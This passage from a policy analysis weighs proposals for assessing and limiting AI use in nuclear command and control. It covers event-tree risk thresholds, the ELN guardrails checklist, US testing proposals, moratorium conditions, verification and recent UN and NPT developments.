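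Deliberate attacks are a more serious problem for the method. Saltini and Pan list cyberattack among the dangers of AI but say less about this problem. An attacker, unlike a faulty chip, can wait for a crisis, then feed false data to the model and disable the backup in the same hour, so multiplying the separate failure rates would badly underestimate the danger. Testers can estimate how often a known attack would succeed, but not how often an enemy will try it or what new attacks the enemy has prepared.

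The ceiling also leaves out two things a government would care about: the other side's reaction and real attacks that the system fails to report. After the 1980 alerts, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind, and a US defence official would not rule out a chain reaction, according to the National Security Archive. An event tree that ends with one's own missiles would not include a launch by the other side. A state can also reduce false alarms by making its warning system less sensitive, at the risk of missing a real attack. A reactor operator in doubt can shut the reactor down, but a military that relies on deterrence will not regard a warning system that stays silent as safe, so it would also want a limit on missed attacks.

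Saltini and Pan accept that states may be unable to quantify the risks with confidence, or may find even the lowest achievable risk too high. They think states should try anyway, because the attempt would reveal that promises of human control are inadequate. This is convincing if a state calculates that false reports would get past its operators too often, since it then learns that a human in the loop is not enough. In 1980 Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, assured Carter that "human safeguards" left "no chance" of irretrievable action. With an event tree, Brown's staff would have had to defend a figure of zero. But if nobody can produce a credible number, the attempt shows only that the risk is unknown. A better reason to try is that people drawing the tree discover which safeguards share the same data, which is useful even if they never agree on a probability.

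An official who wants the system could also skew the calculation, without obviously lying, by choosing a low failure rate for the operators. In the table, raising that rate from 0.05 to 0.5 turns a pass into a fail. Reporting a range of plausible results would be more honest than reporting a single one.

### Guardrails and open questions

The European Leadership Network's other framework, the Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) framework of July 2024, involves no calculation. Belén Bianco and Rishi Paul developed it, and their paper *Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction* (2024) covers six technologies that could affect nuclear decisions: AI, autonomous systems and drones, counter-space capabilities, deepfakes, cyber operations and quantum technologies.

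The framework sorts 14 risks into three categories. Three risks, such as malfunction, come from the technology itself. Four are operational, such as a lack of training, and seven are strategic, such as private companies' control over military technology. For each risk, the framework lists "guardrails", which are things a state should do or promise, and each comes with questions for officials to ask themselves. In the section on cyberattacks, one guardrail begins: "States should conduct vulnerability testing of EDTs-augmented systems in NC3" ("EDTs" are emerging and disruptive technologies). One of its questions is: "How are vulnerability testing procedures conducted?"

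An official could truthfully answer that question with "badly" or "once, in 2019", and the answer would not lead to any decision. Some guardrails are firmer. For instance, states should never delegate launch authority to machines, and should use new technologies only in applications where they have tested them thoroughly. The nearest thing to a general pass mark is a pledge to keep new technologies out of NC3 unless they are "reliable, transparent, and trustworthy". A strict reading would exclude almost any deep learning model, since nobody can fully explain how one works, while a loose reading would exclude nothing. The question attached to the pledge covers how well the state has communicated its commitment, not whether any system meets it.

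The checklist is better at finding neglected problems. It includes matters that an engineer drawing an event tree might never think of, such as whether operators can recognise the signs of a hacked system, or whether debris from anti-satellite tests could damage warning satellites. Bianco and Paul stress that several technologies acting together create risks that none would create alone. A deepfake of a foreign leader declaring war, arriving at the same time as a false radar track, could mislead the people who are supposed to catch the error. Yet the guardrails address each risk separately and include no method for working out what happens when two occur together.

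Bianco and Paul designed the framework so that a state could start using it at once, without negotiating with anyone. They don't claim that its list of risks or measures is complete. The framework works reasonably well as an agenda for an internal review, but the reviewers would have to supply their own standards.

### Tests for the US military

Event trees need data, and a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, suggests how to get some. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, written by a fellow in an AI safety policy programme, proposes that several US defence and nuclear agencies jointly write a standard method of assessment. The method would cover both NC3 and the maintenance of the warhead stockpile. The memo considers the operational risk lower in stockpile maintenance but warns that an insecure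 model could leak weapons data.

The memo proposes three kinds of test. Evaluators would measure confabulation (also called hallucination) under a wide range of realistic conditions, using data similar to what the system would process in use, some of which might be highly secret. They would test people and AI together in conditions close to real deployment, for instance with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also simulate known attacks on the AI system and observe how the system and its operators behave.

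The test of tired operators is the most valuable because it measures the number that the worked example depends on. A language model's score on a public benchmark doesn't measure whether an exhausted officer would believe the model. Together, the tests could replace some of the invented numbers in an event tree with measured ones, though the attack tests would cover only known attacks.

The memo does not set a failure rate at which the military should reject a system, but it does specify who should be responsible. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would carry out the assessments with Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces. That office and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which endorses military requirements and approves trade-offs. This would give people who understand the test results a say in the decision.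 But Strategic Command wants AI to help modernise its network, so it would be helping to judge systems it wants. Civil reactors have a separate regulator to guard against this kind of conflict of interest.

The gap the memo addresses seems to be real. In *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025), Jon Wolfsthal says that, "as far as we can tell", the Pentagon has no standing guidance on whether and how to integrate AI into NC3. Wolfsthal works for the organisation that published the memo, so his statement is not independent evidence. A later report by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) again found experts who saw significant room for policy to reduce the risks.

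### Deciding on one system

The earlier example of the satellite-image model shows where each proposal would be useful. A military has been using the model to count vehicles and now wants it to alert commanders when mobile missile launchers leave their garrisons. One of the GSA guardrails would have states define a system's uses explicitly and keep to them. Alerting commanders is a new use, so the guardrail would rule it out until someone has tested the model for it. The checklist can justify this refusal, but it can't establish whether the model is good enough once the tests are complete.

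The tests in the memo would then show how often the model reports launchers that are not there and how often tired analysts believe those reports. If the analysts believed most of the false reports, a sensible official would reject the system without further calculation. Even if the analysts caught nearly all of them, the official could not decide from the test results alone, because the danger also depends on what else could stop a false alert from leading to a launch.

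An event tree can take that into account if the people who build it have found the important paths. If the tests show only that the analysts' failure rate is between 0.05 and 0.5, and the other numbers are those of the better design in the table, the risk is between 0.5 and 5 in 10 million per year, which could be above or below the threshold. More trials might narrow the range. Until they do, the government has to choose who bears the burden of proof. Saltini and Pan demand that states ensure the risk stays below the threshold, which implies that the burden should fall on whoever wants to install the model.

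## Could the five nuclear-weapon states use shared assessments to reduce risk?

A state can rate its own AI systems, and even set a limit on the risk of an accidental launch, without telling anyone. But Saltini wanted the P5 to use their assessments to agree on restraint. Her 2023 recommendations amount to four steps. Each state rates the uses of AI that it has or is considering. The five then compare their methods and tell one another what they fear. They agree on which models, in which uses, count as high-risk, and all halt those uses.

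For example, one state might assess a language model that suggests responses to a commander in a crisis, find that it is opaque and sometimes hallucinates, and place this use in the high-impact tier. The other four might say they would be alarmed if a rival's commander relied on such advice. All five could then agree not to use opaque models for this purpose. Holding back would not put any of them at a disadvantage, provided that each believed the others would keep the agreement.

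Saltini proposed several ways for the P5 to do this. They would use their national reports to NPT meetings to describe how they manage AI risks. They would take part in "fear mapping", in which each state lists its worries about nuclear uses of AI and a UN disarmament body collates the answers. In regular talks, they would share methods, especially ways of making AI systems reliable. The most ambitious proposal is a shared laboratory where the five would red-team their AI applications together, with testers playing the attacker and looking for ways to make a system fail.

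For less risky models, Saltini wanted the United States to hold separate talks with China and Russia. In track 1 talks, officials would discuss human control and the danger of relying too much on automation. In track 2 talks, experts from outside government would work on testing procedures and practical oversight, with help from AI companies.

Fear mapping is probably the best place to start, because a state can describe what worries it about a rival's systems without describing its own. Even this carries a risk, because a government that admits to fearing AI that tracks submarines also hints that its own submarines may be easy to find.

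In her 2025 brief, Saltini also suggested that the European Union create a task force on AI and nuclear weapons and draft a working paper for the 2026 NPT review conference. She considers the EU well placed to lead because it has a comprehensive AI law. However, that law does not cover military uses, and France is the only EU member with nuclear weapons. The EU could organise meetings and fund research, but it could not make the other four nuclear-weapon states halt anything.

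### What the five agree on

According to Saltini's 2023 report, all five states see AI as useful for early warning, intelligence, decision support and resilient communications, and recognise that operators might trust inaccurate or tampered data. Saltini also infers from public sources that all five reject fully automating nuclear decisions.

The evidence for this agreement is uneven. Saltini compiled a table of the NC3 functions in which each state sees a use for AI. It cites official American sources for every function, but for Russia it cites only experts, whose views do not bind the government. Rejecting full automation also rules out very little. Some of the Russian experts see a possible use for AI in sending launch orders semi-automatically. A government could adopt this while still insisting that a person makes the decision.

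The five states differ on what keeping a human in the loop involves. Saltini found that the United States was clear that people must make the final decision, and that Britain and France were similarly firm about human involvement. Official Chinese documents did not specify AI's role in nuclear weapons, although Chinese scholars and some officers expected it to remain a supporting one. Russia was even less transparent. She also found little debate about AI in auxiliary systems, which have no direct link to command and control. Mistakes in these systems could still reach the people who make the decision.

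Because the five states' doctrines differ, the same restriction would burden some more than others. Russia treats an attack on its NC3 as possible grounds for using nuclear weapons and is especially concerned that the network keep working after an attack. It might therefore resist limits on AI in communications. France plans to be able to operate without AI in extreme situations, so it would give up less. Chinese analysts worry that AI could help an enemy destroy China's forces before they can retaliate, and China wants nuclear-weapon states not to use AI-enabled systems against one another's strategic assets. A scheme limited to AI inside NC3 would not address that worry.

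The United States publishes far more about its systems than China or Russia, so a comparison based on public documents would expose American systems to the most scrutiny. American officials might reasonably ask for something in return.

### When would a moratorium end?

Saltini's July 2023 commentary, her November report and ELN's summary page for the report all propose a moratorium, but they contain five different conditions for ending it.

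| Text | When the halt would end |
|---|---|
| July commentary, near the start | When the technology is fully explainable and its limitations are solved |
| July commentary, later | When states have explored and mitigated the risks and have formal regulations |
| July commentary, near the end | When robust criteria for deployment exist, or the models become substantially more interpretable and reliable |
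| November report | When the models are entirely interpretable and their technological risks are solved |
| ELN summary page | When states have developed and agreed on a comprehensive risk framework |

The halt could be permanent under the condition in Saltini's report, because researchers may never make a large neural network entirely interpretable. Under the summary page's condition, five governments could end the halt by agreeing on a framework, even if the models had not improved.

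The summary page's condition is also circular. Saltini wants the framework to determine which models the moratorium covers, so the P5 need at least a rough version before the moratorium can begin, yet the moratorium would end once the framework was complete. The most sensible reading is that the P5 would start with a crude rule, such as no large language models in the most sensitive parts of NC3, and later replace it with a more precise one.

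In the commentary, Saltini cites the 1992 American moratorium on nuclear tests as a precedent, arguing that the pause gave the United States time to review its practices and made it easier to support the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. But other countries cannot detect the installation of software, whereas they can detect a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away. The precedent is also less encouraging because, according to the Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, the failure of nine states, including the United States, China and Russia, to ratify the treaty has left the norm against testing at risk.

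By December 2024, Saltini had become more sceptical of bans. She and Pan criticised excluding "certain types of frontier AI systems" because such a rule is not technology-neutral and does not guarantee an acceptably low risk of accidental launch. They warned that it could create a "false sense of security". The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 support their warning, since they show that a warning system can be dangerous without any deep learning models. A ban on named types of model would also miss new types that were just as dangerous.

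The two positions are compatible if the moratorium is temporary and depends on a system's rating, regardless of the kind of model it uses. Saltini had a similar scoring system in mind in 2023, but she also singled out large language models and other foundation models, which developers can adapt to many tasks. In the 2025 brief, she asks for thresholds but not a moratorium.

In 2023 Saltini wanted the P5 to impose a moratorium swiftly. Saltini and Pan later proposed that the United States and China first agree on measurable safety objectives, then bring in other states through the P5 and the NPT. Two governments can probably agree on a method more easily than five. But nobody can yet calculate the risk of an accidental launch convincingly, so officials could tell whether they were obeying a crude ban but not a numerical ceiling.

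### Can rivals trust one another's ratings?

Lin thinks that states are very unlikely to reach acceptable agreements on AI and nuclear weapons, because they could not verify compliance. In earlier arms control, satellites could observe a rival building submarines and missile silos or testing missiles, but AI development takes place indoors, mostly for civilian purposes. Lin argues that inspectors would be little help, because they would have to see the code running on a computer to know what it was doing, and a determined state could easily disguise its purpose. A state could also install a different model the day after the inspectors left.

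This is a strong objection to a moratorium, and Saltini partly concedes it in the 2025 brief, accepting that there is no simple way to verify even a promise of human control. Saltini and Pan argue that the difficulty of verifying rigid rules favours broad safety goals, but a numerical goal would be no easier to verify. If Russia announced that its risk of an accidental launch was below an agreed ceiling, the other four states could not check the secret failure rates behind the claim.

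The objection is weaker for some kinds of AI. Lin is mainly concerned with AI that would help one state destroy another's nuclear forces, such as software that finds submarines. A state benefits from secretly keeping such a tool. But a warning model that raises false alarms also endangers the state that owns it, so the owner has a reason to remove it whatever its rivals do. For risks like this, Lin recommends self-restraint. Comparing assessments could support self-restraint by alerting a government to a danger it had missed. However, a government that believes a faster model would give it an advantage in a crisis still has a reason to cheat, and its rivals would probably not find out.

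Secrecy is an obstacle even for states that intend to be honest. Admitting that a warning model is easily fooled would show enemies where to attack, and other states may not believe a government that says its model is excellent. Sharing methods is safer than sharing results, since a state could publish its criteria, the kinds of tests it requires and the office that approves a system without revealing what the tests found. Saltini recommends sharing methods, but she does not say how much of their results the P5 would need to disclose before they could agree on a halt.

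States also have an incentive to understate risk, especially if a high rating would force them to give something up. The loosely defined tiers make this easy, and a rival that suspected a rating was too low could not prove it.

The P5 could avoid some of these problems by rating invented systems first. Each state would independently rate the same fictional warning model, using the same description, test results and safeguards. If two states put the model in the moderate tier and three put it in the high tier, they would learn that they were interpreting the tiers differently before a treaty depended on them. No state would have to reveal secrets or have much reason to lie. The exercise could improve the method, but it could not verify a halt because it would not show whether any state applied the agreed standard to its real systems.

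The secrecy problem is worst for the shared red-teaming laboratory. A state that submitted its real warning model would help its rivals learn how to deceive it. They might exploit a weakness before the state could fix it, or not disclose the most useful weakness they found. No military is likely to accept this. The laboratory would be more realistic if it tested publicly available models or ones built for the purpose. Some risk would remain, because an attack that works on one model often works on similar ones, but the five states could develop common tests without handing over anything they use.

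### What governments have done

Governments have mostly made promises about human control, and these promises differ in scope. In July 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States told an NPT review conference that they would keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. At a meeting in Peru on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

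The 2022 wording is broader because it also covers the warning data and military advice that inform a decision. The 2024 wording would allow a fully automated warning chain as long as a person made the final decision. Lin points out that promises to keep humans "in the loop" also leave unclear whether the loop includes the assessment of early-warning data. When Saltini wrote her 2025 brief, Russia had made no similar statement, though Russian experts agreed that human judgement should remain central.

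Congress set out a related principle in the defence authorisation act for 2025, which made it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. That statement contains no test for deciding whether a particular system complies.

The second international summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in Seoul in September 2024, produced a non-binding document with wording close to the 2022 statement. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan supported it, while China took part but did not sign. Two months later, Xi agreed to the narrower wording with Biden. China may be willing to promise human control of the final decision but reluctant to promise more, though it may have had other objections to the Seoul document.

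Some opponents of nuclear weapons have also been wary of such language. The United States launched a declaration on military AI in 2023 that originally included a passage on human control of nuclear use, but removed it that November. According to US officials who spoke to Saltini confidentially, some governments feared that rules for using nuclear weapons would make the weapons seem legitimate. A common risk threshold for NC3 could meet the same resistance, because it would imply that some risk of accidental nuclear war is acceptable.

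The UN General Assembly took the most direct action so far on 1 December 2025, when it adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In this non-binding resolution, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of NC3. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into practice and to inform relevant forums voluntarily, which resembles Saltini's proposal for national reports. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, France, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against the resolution, and China abstained.

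According to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026), the three Western states complained that the text left out AI's potential benefits for NC3. All three had already promised human control, so they were probably not voting against it. Russia considered it premature for the General Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear-weapon states had done so. On its face, this is an argument for the kind of P5 discussion that Saltini wants.

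The United States also voted against a broader resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. The American delegation said the text risked leading to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology, according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). The United States could make the same objection to a shared laboratory or a common scoring system.

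Saltini had hoped that the NPT's 2026 review conference would take up AI. The conference ended in May, the third in a row to finish without an agreed outcome, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. InDepthNews reported that negotiators had already dropped a passage on AI in nuclear command and control, which only Russia had opposed in earlier drafts. The passage would not have been adopted anyway, because the whole document failed, apparently over American demands for references to Iran's nuclear programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). But Russia's objection makes it harder to read its earlier position as a sign that it is eager to talk.

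Other states have continued to put pressure on the nuclear-weapon states. In October 2026, the UN announced a new initiative on military AI, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). On 4 December, at a UN conference, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, according to an Associated Press story on 95.5 WSB, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

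On 16 July 2026, a non-governmental assembly of Nobel laureates, scientists, religious leaders and others went further by adopting the Rome Declaration, which calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. The declaration, which does not bind any government, also calls for fail-safe reviews, in which each state checks whether AI could take over or manipulate its nuclear forces.

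Nikita Gryazin responded eleven days later in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026). Gryazin thinks a treaty deserves serious consideration but would take time, and that states should meanwhile update existing tools, such as crisis hotlines and advance notice of military exercises. Gryazin also thinks the P5 should develop a common agenda on human control, communication about AI incidents and how warning systems treat AI assessments. A hotline has an advantage over a moratorium because it can help stop a false alarm from turning into a war even if neither side knows what software the other uses.

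Gryazin also defines human control more usefully than the governments have. This definition requires decision-makers to know when AI has produced an assessment, to be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence levels, and to have the authority and time to disregard it. The P5 could test these conditions in an exercise with an invented system and compare the results without discussing their real systems.

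No state is publicly known to have adopted Saltini's framework. None of the P5 has published a rating based on it, and they have not announced a moratorium or opened a shared laboratory. Governments may be using similar criteria in secret, and some of their promises overlap with her recommendations, but the promises of human control predate her report. ELN itself did not mention the framework or a moratorium in its response to the Rome Declaration.
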